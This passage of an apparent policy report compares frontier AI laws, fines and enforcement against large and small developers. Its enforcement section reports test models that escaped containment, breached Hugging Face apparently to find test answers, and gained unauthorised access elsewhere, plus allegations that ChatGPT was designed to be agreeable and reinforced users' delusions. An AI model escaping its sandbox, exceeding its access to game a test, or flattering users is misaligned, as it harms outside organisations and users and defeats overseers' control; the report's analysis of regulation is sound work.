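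The maximum fine for most breaches would be $1 million per violation per day. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. These orders could apply to any frontier developer, including one with too little revenue for California to fine.

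The bill would also override state laws on the same subjects. According to its summary, these include SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, but not general laws or rules on how people use AI. A lab would face fewer laws but larger fines. Overriding state law would usually leave fewer enforcers who are independent of the president, but the FRONTIER Act partly avoids this by letting state attorneys general opt in and sue for the federal penalties themselves. Only the commerce secretary, however, could issue an emergency order.

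The Senate's plans were less settled. In September, senators were discussing a duty of care, which would oblige developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could demand proof of those steps. The draft bill would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In October, Grube (2026), in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, reported an interview in which Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, argued that Congress should make safety rules before something "horrifying" happens.

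A duty of care could be tougher than SB 53, since a lab could not satisfy it by writing itself an easy framework. But lawyers can argue for years about what "reasonable" means, and the labs can afford more lawyers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups in a letter urging senators not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". They wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed, with mandatory independent audits.

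### How cheaper training defeats a threshold

A threshold based on computing power can exempt small developers and still cover powerful models only as long as those models are expensive to train. As chips get cheaper, small developers can afford to train models that cross the threshold. As training methods improve, developers can build powerful models that stay below it.

As chips improve, the same number of operations costs less. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $140 million today would cost $35 million in four years, and a law with a fixed computing threshold would cover much smaller companies. California's revenue test protects those companies from fines, but the European rules have no such test and would burden more small developers over time unless the Commission raised its thresholds.

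As methods improve, models need fewer operations to reach a given level of ability, so a future model as capable as today's largest could fall outside the law entirely. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the number of operations needed had been halving about every eight months for language models. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years.

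This has already happened once, in December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3. The model did about as well on many tests as the leading American models of a few months earlier. Its training took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the European one for systemic risk. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million. That figure leaves out staff, research and failed experiments, so a newcomer could not have built a similar model for that price, but both thresholds count only operations.

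Distillation is a low-cost way to develop a small model by training it on the outputs of a large one. The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing power. The final version adopts California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). California has no such rule for distilled models.

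Legislators could let a regulator adjust the thresholds. The AI Act allows the Commission to change the Act's thresholds as technology improves. In California, a state department must recommend updates every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let its new official raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though it would require that official to consider more efficient training, which is the best reason to lower them.

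The threshold should rise with the frontier if the main worry is that the most advanced models will do things nobody has seen before, since the law can then safely exempt last year's models. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become less dangerous because a better model exists. If that is the main worry, a threshold that only rises would exempt more developers of dangerous models every year.

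### Regulating companies instead of models

The Carnegie Endowment's 2025 paper proposes regulating companies according to their characteristics rather than those of each model. A law might cover any company that spends more than about $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Regulators could then inspect all of the company's conduct, including how it secures its models and what it does with them before release. The company could not avoid the law by training a model with slightly fewer computing operations. Spending is also easier to check than the number of operations in a training run, because accountants already audit it.

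Such a law would exempt small developers even more reliably than SB 53 does, but it would exempt them no matter how dangerous their models were. A spending threshold would not cover a group of 20 people even if it trained a model capable of attacking a power grid. Supporters can reply that the largest spenders will usually reach a dangerous capability first, which gives governments some time to prepare for the small groups that follow.

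The American laws and bills mix the two approaches. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act apply their revenue tests only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company could spend $10 billion on AI and be covered by neither if it trained several models just below that threshold. The revenue tests could also exclude well-funded labs with hardly any revenue. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised about $3 billion before it had released a product. A lab like that could train a frontier model and still not count as large under either text, but a test based on spending alone would include it.

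### What the fines mean to a large lab

Suppose a frontier lab has revenue of $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Time the lab needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, or a first violation of RAISE | $1 million | About 10 minutes |
| Later violation of RAISE | $3 million | About half an hour |
| FRONTIER Act, most breaches | $1 million a day | About 10 minutes for each day of the breach |
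| FRONTIER Act, disobeying an emergency order | $10 million a day | About 1 hour 45 minutes for each day |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion | About 11 days |

If a lab has a 50 per cent chance of being caught, a fine of $1 million discourages only breaches worth less than $500,000. That may be enough to make a lab file a report on time, since filing costs little, but it would not make a lab delay a release worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

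If a lab could gain $1 billion by skipping a safety evaluation and releasing its model early, the fine would have to be $2 billion, at the same odds, to offset that gain. California would need to prove 2,000 separate violations to fine a lab that much. Under the FRONTIER Act, the ordinary penalty for a single violation would take five and a half years to reach $2 billion. The penalty for disobeying an emergency order would take 200 days, but one order lasts only 90 days, in which the penalty would reach $900 million.

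Even the European fine, at up to $1.5 billion, would leave the breach profitable in this example. The lab would pay $750 million on average and keep $250 million of its gain. The chance of detection would have to rise to 67 per cent to eliminate the expected profit.

A lab inside a larger company could face a larger fine. Freshfields reads the 3 per cent as applying to the turnover of the whole corporate group. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be around $12 billion. A one-in-12 chance of paying that would be enough to cancel a $1 billion gain. Alphabet's maximum would be eight times that of an independent lab with $50 billion in revenue, although both might gain equally from releasing a model early.

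Fast growth weakens the European fine further, because the Commission applies the percentage to turnover in the preceding financial year. If a lab's revenue rose from $10 billion one year to $50 billion the next, its maximum fine in the second year would be $300 million, or about two days of that year's revenue.

These calculations include only the fine. A lab that is caught might also lose customers, face lawsuits or have to withdraw its model, which the Commission can demand under the AI Act. But the calculations also use the maximum fine, which enforcers seldom impose.

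### A European cap above a company's whole turnover

The maximum European fine for model developers is proportionally larger for small companies. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets it at 3 per cent of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so the smaller the company, the larger the share of its turnover the fine can take. For any company with a turnover under €15 million, the maximum fine exceeds a full year's turnover.

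The AI Act caps fines for small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, at the lower of the two amounts. But this rule applies only to fines under Article 99, which national authorities impose for other breaches. Article 101, which governs fines on model developers, has no equivalent. Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* likewise lists the rule under the general penalties and treats fines on model developers separately.

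Under the AI Act, a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000, or 3 per cent of its turnover, for selling a recruitment tool that broke the rules on high-risk systems. If it broke the rules on general-purpose models, the maximum would be €15 million, which is 250 times as much and seven and a half times its turnover.

The Commission is unlikely to impose a fine that large, because Article 101 requires fines to be proportionate and the Court of Justice of the European Union can reduce or cancel them. A small developer would probably pay a small fine. Still, the threat may frighten a company that cannot afford a long case into settling, while a lab with $50 billion in revenue knows that no single fine can exceed 11 days' revenue. Of the laws in force, this one comes closest to fitting the strong version of the prediction, but only if officials choose to use it that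 way.

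## Whom have regulators and prosecutors pursued over AI so far?

Ten American states and the Canadian province of British Columbia sued OpenAI between June and November 2026, and all eleven cases are still open. They rest mainly on older laws against misleading consumers or endangering the public. Federal agencies have finished at least ten cases against much smaller companies since 2024, nearly all for exaggerating what their AI could do. Whether the authorities appear to target small companies or the large labs therefore depends on whether one counts finished cases or new ones.

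### The Hugging Face break-in

Several of the cases against frontier labs follow from an accident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack computer systems, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records* (Knowles, 2026) describes how the models found an unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI said the models were looking for the answers to the test. They reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered anything it offers to the public.

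Anthropic disclosed a similar accident, in which a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

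The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In some incidents, agents broke into foreign government databases that held health information, and in another they gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. Bonta's office says it still lacks details of most incidents because OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations.

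The suit makes two legal claims, public nuisance and unfair competition. A public nuisance is something that endangers a whole community, such as a polluted river, and a court can order whoever caused it to fix it. The state's unfair competition law forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. California says OpenAI broke that law by promising strict controls on its tests and failing to apply them.

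The maximum penalty OpenAI could face depends on how a court counts violations, because the unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 for each one. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the maximum would be $200,000. If the court instead counted one violation for each of a million Californian customers whom OpenAI had misled, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Judges have wide discretion over the final amount. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related one, for misleading marketing of surgical mesh.

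A court order about testing could matter more than the penalty. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI stop testing in the way that led to the break-in. If OpenAI had to prove before each experiment that its test environments were secure, its research would slow down, and it could not treat that delay as a routine expense. But nuisance cases can take many years. California counties and cities sued lead paint makers in 2000 and settled in 2019 for $305 million, after a trial judge had awarded $1.15 billion.

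OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). The objection has some merit, since Anthropic's model also attacked outsiders. Bonta could answer that OpenAI learned of its own attack only from Hugging Face and has withheld information about the others. OpenAI is complaining that California treats it worse than other frontier labs, and nobody has suggested that California overlooked OpenAI and punished a start-up for the same thing.

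### Florida and the other states

Florida sued first, on 1 June, before the break-in, over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to users. The suit makes ten claims under consumer protection law and seeks to hold Altman, the chief executive, personally liable, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026). Rohrer's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026) reports that the attorney general, James Uthmeier, had earlier widened an investigation of OpenAI to cover possible criminal charges.

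On 28 September Uthmeier went further and asked a judge to halt OpenAI's development of new models until it had additional safety measures in place (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* adds that the measures would have to come from third parties and that the request would bar minors from ChatGPT. A halt would probably cost OpenAI far more than any fine in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. It would also leave existing models running, so the people and businesses that depend on them would have less reason to object than if a court withdrew a model. But judges rarely grant such broad orders before a trial, and Florida would have to connect harm from a chatbot to models that OpenAI has not yet built.

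On 3 August, fifteen Republican attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the break-in. They told the company to preserve its records, hand over documents and model logs, and protect employees who reported wrongdoing. They also asked it to stop this type of testing until it could show that it could contain the models. The letter had no legal force by itself, but Alabama, one of the fifteen, followed on 24 August with a subpoena, which a court can enforce. Alabama is investigating whether OpenAI broke the state's law on deceptive trade practices (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

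On 14 October eight more states sued in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and simulate compassion so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves or others. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want changes to the product, civil penalties and damages. Some also want courts to restrict work on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values. OpenAI pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, and said it would work with states on rules for the whole industry.

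Seven of these eight attorneys general are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), and so is Uthmeier. Altman's donation to President Trump's inauguration has evidently not protected OpenAI from Republican state officials. The same article notes that the group is much smaller than the 42 attorneys general who took action against Meta in 2023.

Meta had already agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety when the eight states sued OpenAI, according to Levy (2026) in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. That is about 9 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue, roughly the same proportion that Facebook paid the FTC in 2019. The settlement concerned social media rather than AI, but it is strong evidence that states can obtain large sums from a company of this size.

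### The European inquiries

The European Commission's AI Office started by questioning a much wider group. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, it sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. More than 30 developers received them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such developers before the office, had found it very cooperative until then.

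By October the office was also asking about the summer's accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, publicly described questions about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

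Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the accidents. Huxiu sets out the argument that it doesn't. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The duties to test a model, secure it and report serious incidents fall on "providers", meaning those who put a model on the market, so they may not cover a model that escapes from a laboratory before it goes on sale. OpenAI said the break-in did not involve any model it planned to release soon.

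One reply is that the accidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, as people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg, according to Stanciuc. Another is that, under the Commission's own guidelines, a model's life begins with its main training run, long before release, and its provider is expected to manage systemic risks throughout. That reading gives the Commission the strongest case if a lab later sells the model or a version of it, and the weakest if the lab locks away an experimental model after an accident, as OpenAI did with the more capable of its two.

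If the narrow reading prevails, both labs could escape because of a gap in the law rather than leniency. The gap would also help frontier labs more than small developers, since a company that only adapts models already on the market has little unreleased work for the exemption to cover.

The Commission has not yet opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it was preparing them against both companies and might begin that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The AI Office had not fined any model developer four months after gaining the power to do so. Preparing a case in that time would be quick for the EU, where large enforcement cases routinely take years. The two companies closest to a formal case are both frontier labs.

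### The terms of OpenAI's restructuring

California and Delaware had already extracted promises from OpenAI without accusing it of anything. A non-profit had controlled OpenAI since it was founded, and in 2025 the company wanted a more conventional structure to raise money. The two states' attorneys general supervise charities, and either could have gone to court to stop the change. In October 2025 they agreed not to object, on certain conditions.

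The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a stake of about 26 per cent and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. In decisions on safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the interests of shareholders. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

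These are stronger obligations than most companies accept in a settlement. OpenAI accepted them because it needed something from the states, which gave the attorneys general leverage that no fine could have. But the conditions mostly cover decision-making and releases, and the models that attacked Hugging Face nine months later were in a test. A committee that can block a launch offers little protection during tests unless it also monitors them.

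California sued both OpenAI's foundation and the company about a year after approving their new structure. Bonta was evidently still willing to take OpenAI to court after negotiating with it.

### Small companies that exaggerated

Most completed American cases over AI concern false advertising. The FTC announced five in September 2024 under the name Operation AI Comply, and more followed. The SEC has also brought cases against companies that misled investors about AI, a practice lawyers call "AI washing".

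| Company | Agency, year | What the company allegedly misrepresented | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | FTC, 2024 | Its "robot lawyer" could replace a human one | $193,000 |
| Evolv | FTC, 2024 | Its scanners found weapons and ignored harmless objects | Some schools could cancel contracts |
| IntelliVision | FTC, 2024 | Its face recognition had no racial or gender bias | No payment |
| accessiBe | FTC, 2025 | Its tool made any website accessible to disabled people | $1 million |
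| Workado | FTC, 2025 | It detected AI-written text with 98 per cent accuracy | No payment |
| Delphia | SEC, 2024 | It used clients' data to make AI investment predictions | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions | SEC, 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | $175,000 |
| Rimar Capital | SEC, 2024 | It traded with AI | $310,000 in penalties |
| Presto Automation | SEC, 2025 | Its drive-through system needed no human order-takers | No penalty |

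The nine cases brought in about $1.9 million, and four of the companies paid nothing, partly because the FTC usually cannot fine a first offence of this kind. The orders against small companies were not very harsh.

Nearly all of these cases are about honesty. The FTC said Workado's detector was right 53 per cent of the time on ordinary text, a failure that hurts customers but endangers no one else. The Evolv case did involve physical danger, because a school that trusts a scanner may let in a weapon. The FTC described an incident in which one student stabbed another with a seven-inch knife that an Evolv scanner had missed. Even so, the agency had to treat the case as one about advertising.

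The FTC also pursued Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool. In 2024 the agency accused the company of giving customers the means to deceive, because the tool could write detailed product reviews from almost no information. Rytr accepted an order not to sell any service for writing reviews. Two of the five commissioners dissented, arguing that the tool had honest uses and that the agency had not shown that the tool had caused harm. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, later became chairman, and in December 2025 the FTC set the order aside, citing the Trump administration's plan to remove obstacles to AI.

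Of these FTC cases, Rytr's came closest to holding a developer responsible for what others might do with its model. The agency ultimately released Rytr, a small company, so frontier labs are not the only developers to have benefited from the federal retreat from AI enforcement.

Some founders of small companies have fared much worse. In April 2025 federal prosecutors and the SEC charged Albert Saniger, who founded the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors of more than $40 million. Saniger told them that AI completed the purchases, but according to prosecutors people in the Philippines did the work by hand. Prosecutors brought similar charges in 2024 against the founder of Joonko, a recruitment start-up. No one at a frontier lab faces criminal charges over AI, although Florida is trying to make Altman pay personally. But faking a product to raise money differs from failing to prevent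 harm from a real one, and founders of large companies also go to prison for comparable fraud, as Sam Bankman-Fried of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX did.

### Federal inquiries into OpenAI

The FTC has investigated OpenAI too. In July 2023 it sent the company a long list of demands about data security and ChatGPT's false statements about real people. By the end of 2025, it had announced neither charges nor a settlement. In its July 2025 AI plan, the Trump administration told the agency to review inherited investigations and drop legal theories that would burden innovation too much. In September 2025 the FTC ordered OpenAI, Google's parent, Meta, xAI and three others to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. Those orders were for an industry study, which may or may not lead to cases.

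The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024 that the SEC was examining whether OpenAI had misled its investors, but no public case followed over the next two years.

This is the best evidence in the federal record for the strong version of the claim. Within about two years, the FTC finished several cases against small companies, while its investigation of the largest chatbot developer produced no public result. But outsiders cannot tell why, and the cases against small companies were easy. An investigator can test a text detector in an afternoon, but proving that ChatGPT's errors amount to an unfair practice would raise legal questions that no court has settled.

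### Privacy regulators

Unlike the American record, Italy's includes two similar cases from one authority. In February 2023, its data-protection regulator ordered Luka, the small American company that makes the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italians' data. It gave OpenAI the same order over ChatGPT the following month. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks, until it had improved its privacy notices and age checks.

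In December 2024 the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million for training on personal data without a proper legal basis, failing to report a data leak, and lacking adequate age checks. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million on similar grounds, apart from the leak. OpenAI's fine was three times as large but came to only about 0.4 per cent of its 2024 revenue. Luka is so much smaller that its fine must have taken a far greater share of its revenue.

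OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled its fine in March 2026. The regulator pursued both companies, but its decisions would have hurt the small one more even if both had stood. The annulment widened that gap, though it was the court's decision and not a sign of hesitation by the regulator. South Korea had fined OpenAI over the same leak in 2023, but only a token 3.6 million won, or less than $3,000.

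The heaviest privacy fines on an AI developer have fallen on a small one, Clearview AI, a face recognition company with a few dozen staff. It copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a search engine for the police. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU, denies that EU law applies to it and had not paid the earlier fines when the Dutch regulator announced its own. The regulator said it was considering whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. Clearview has behaved more like a company beyond the reach of enforcement than a small one crushed by it, so the case supports the strong version less well than the fines alone suggest.

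The regulators' cases against xAI are newer. In April 2025, Ireland's privacy regulator opened an inquiry into the use of public posts on the social network X to train xAI's model Grok. In January 2026, users discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real people, including children, to remove their clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X under the EU's law on online platforms, California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing such images, and the British and Irish privacy regulators began investigations. None of these actions had led to a fine by March 2026.

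Those two blocks, like Italy's order in 2023, show that authorities are sometimes willing to suspend a frontier lab's model. But none of the three countries depended much on the model at the time, and each restored access within weeks.

Meta and Google, which both build frontier models, have paid large sums in AI cases that were not about safety. In 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion, about 1 per cent of its annual revenue, for using face recognition on people's photographs without their consent. France's competition authority fined Google €250 million the same year, partly for training its chatbot on news articles without telling the publishers.

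### How well the record fits the prediction

| | Frontier labs and their parent companies | Smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of users or outsiders: open | Eleven suits against OpenAI; Alabama's investigation; EU inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic; cases over Grok's images | Kentucky's suit against the chatbot company Character.AI |
| Safety: concluded | No penalty | Rytr, at the edge of the category, with its order set aside |
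| Misleading customers or investors about AI: concluded | No penalty | The nine cases above, for about $1.9 million |
| Privacy or use of data: concluded | OpenAI, €15 million, annulled; Meta, $1.4 billion; Google, €250 million | Luka, €5 million; Clearview, more than €90 million, largely uncollected |

Safety cases offer little support for the strong version of the claim. When an accident or a chatbot has hurt someone, authorities have mostly pursued frontier labs, especially OpenAI. They have not punished a small developer for letting an agent escape while excusing a lab that did the same. There may not be two such incidents to compare yet, since few small developers run hundreds of agents that can break into another company.

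Only smaller companies have been penalised for misleading claims, largely because there are far more of them. If 5,000 small American companies sell AI products, ten federal cases have reached 0.2 per cent of them. The states have sued one frontier lab out of perhaps five, or 20 per cent. As with corporate crime, nobody knows how often each group breaks the law.

The weak version is about how cases against the labs end, and too few have ended to test it properly. The outcomes so far lean towards supporting it. OpenAI's one substantial fine did not stand, and Meta could afford what it paid Texas. Meta's $18 billion settlement is evidence against it, and an order that slowed OpenAI's research would be too.

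As evidence, the eleven suits are also closer to one observation than to eleven, because they all have the same defendant and eight of them came on one day in a coordinated effort. The break-in also came to light in an unusual way, because the victim was a technology company that could trace the attack and had reason to talk about it. California says OpenAI has lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but the public knows the details of only a few of those incidents.

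## What do AI rules cost small developers?

AI rules can cost a small developer a lot even if no regulator ever contacts it. Suppose a law makes every company that sells an AI product spend $500,000 on lawyers and testing. That is 25 per cent of a year's revenue for a start-up that earns $2 million a year, but 0.001 per cent for a frontier lab that earns $50 billion.

Few compliance costs are completely fixed. A lab has more models to test and more regulators to answer than a start-up does. But even if the lab spent 1,000 times as much as the start-up, or $500 million, that would be only 1 per cent of its revenue.

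### Compliance costs by company size

The smallest companies in the United States don't spend the largest share of their money on compliance, as they would if fixed costs dominated. Trebbi and Zhang's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* estimates the share of each company's wage bill that pays for regulatory work, using descriptions of the tasks in each occupation and wage data from about 1.2 million workplaces for 2002 to 2014. The average was between 1.3 and 3.3 per cent, depending on how broadly regulatory work was defined. Companies with around 500 employees spent the largest share, 47 per cent higher than that of the smallest companies and 18 per cent higher than that of the largest. By these figures, the largest companies' share was about a quarter higher than the smallest companies' share.

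In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers give two reasons for this pattern. Many rules exempt small businesses, so costs climb as a company outgrows the exemptions. A company with more than about 500 employees can hire specialists and spread their cost over more staff. Differences in enforcement did not explain the pattern.

The figure for small companies is thus low partly because of exemptions, and it doesn't show what a rule without them would cost. It also excludes outside lawyers' fees, the initial effort of learning the rules, and abandoned products. All three probably matter more to a start-up than to an established business.

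### What happened after the GDPR

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, covers companies of every size, so it comes closer to showing what an AI law without a threshold might do. For *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate at which developers launched new ones fell by 47 per cent. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much, so many of the apps that were never launched would have found users. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one they had already built.

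Some of this effect may have had other causes. The GDPR applied to any app with European users, wherever its developer was, so the researchers had no good group of unaffected apps for comparison. They also counted apps rather than companies, and large companies withdraw apps too.

Other researchers looked at whether the GDPR helped big companies take business from small ones. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. A week after the law took effect, the websites had cut their use of suppliers by 15 per cent. They were more likely to keep the big ones, especially Google and Facebook, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent. By the end of 2018 both changes had disappeared, except that concentration among advertising suppliers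 was still 6 per cent higher. Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose.

Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. Small suppliers had already lost ground by then, probably because websites thought a well-known supplier was legally safer.

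The GDPR's effect on profits was modest. *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) found that technology companies with greater exposure to European consumers earned 2.1 per cent less profit after the law took effect, while their sales did not change. The loss faded from 2019. Small companies fared worse when size was measured by employees or assets, but not when it was measured by sales. Those with fewer employees lost about two percentage points more than those with many. Tech Monitor had reported that an earlier draft estimated much larger losses, of 12 per cent for small IT companies and 4.6 per cent for large ones. The published version's conclusions are more cautious, partly because its data include relatively few small companies.

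*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compares European companies with similar American ones, using seven years of records from a cloud-computing provider. It estimates that the GDPR raised the cost of using data by 22 per cent on average, and by less for larger companies. Because most companies spend little on data, their total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. But this estimate excludes the fixed costs that weigh most on a start-up.

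The GDPR probably hurt small technology companies more than large ones, but the effects that researchers measured with a comparison group are much smaller than the collapse in new apps.

### How duties reach exempt developers

California's and New York's frontier laws exempt nearly all small developers, but an exempt developer may still have to do some of the same work.

A start-up might take on a duty by adapting a model that the law covers. SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied to anyone who spent more than $10 million and used more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a covered model, according to *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026). Few start-ups could afford that, and the EU's test for fine-tuning also exempts most of them.

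Contracts affect many more small developers, because a start-up that builds its product on a frontier lab's model has to accept the lab's usage policy. Anthropic's policy, as revised in 2025, requires customers who offer the public legal or medical advice through Claude to have a qualified professional review it and to disclose that they use AI. If a lab believes a customer has broken its terms, it can cut the customer off without first proving the violation in court. It can also tighten its terms in response to a new law. The AI Act gives start-ups some help by requiring developers of general-purpose models to provide documentation to the companies that build on them.

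Small developers also face demands from customers. A bank that buys an AI tool remains responsible to its own regulator if the tool fails, so it may ask the seller for test results, a security certificate and insurance. Under the AI Act, a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's developer the information and help needed to comply. A small supplier can also lose the sale to a larger one, as many did after the GDPR took effect.

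Some small developers let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. They lose the EU's relief for open models if they charge for access, and they have little control over what users do. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of real people without their consent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the ban also covers systems not designed for this purpose if their developers could foresee such images and failed to take reasonable precautions. The ban has no size threshold, so even two people who release an image model must build in safeguards, which a determined user may be able to remove.

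Small developers are also subject to more general laws. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. Many cover narrow subjects that most developers can ignore, such as deepfakes in election campaigns. But Illinois has a law against discriminatory AI in hiring, and California has its own rules on automated employment systems. A start-up that sells software for sorting job applications in both states has to satisfy customers bound by both sets of rules.

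### Published estimates for AI rules

Most available estimates concern the EU's rules on high-risk systems, such as AI for recruitment or medical devices. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. The German AI Association, which represents companies that would have to pay, put the cost at €300,000 a year. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* breaks that figure down into more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff.

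ACT | The App Association's *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026) cites European Commission figures of hundreds of thousands of euros in compliance costs for a single high-risk product. ACT lobbies for small app developers, but Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple provided more than half of its funding.

Compliance costs of €300,000 a year would equal 15 per cent of the revenue of a start-up that earns €2 million. A medical-device company that already has a quality management system would pay less, and a start-up that sells a writing assistant would avoid most of these costs because its product isn't high-risk. The estimates are plausible for the companies they describe, but they don't show what AI regulation would cost a typical small developer.

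### Relief for small companies

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, partly to reduce these costs. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives somewhat larger companies help that had been available only to small and medium-sized ones. To qualify, a company must have no more than 749 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Qualifying companies can now use simplified documents that certifying bodies must accept. They also face lower expectations for quality management and lower caps on fines, and get priority access to sandboxes.

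The German association had supported this change, arguing in its paper on the proposal (KIBV, 2026) that companies that have just outgrown the official definition of a small business still struggle with compliance and raising money. Trebbi and Zhang's results support that argument, since American compliance costs peaked at companies with about 500 employees.

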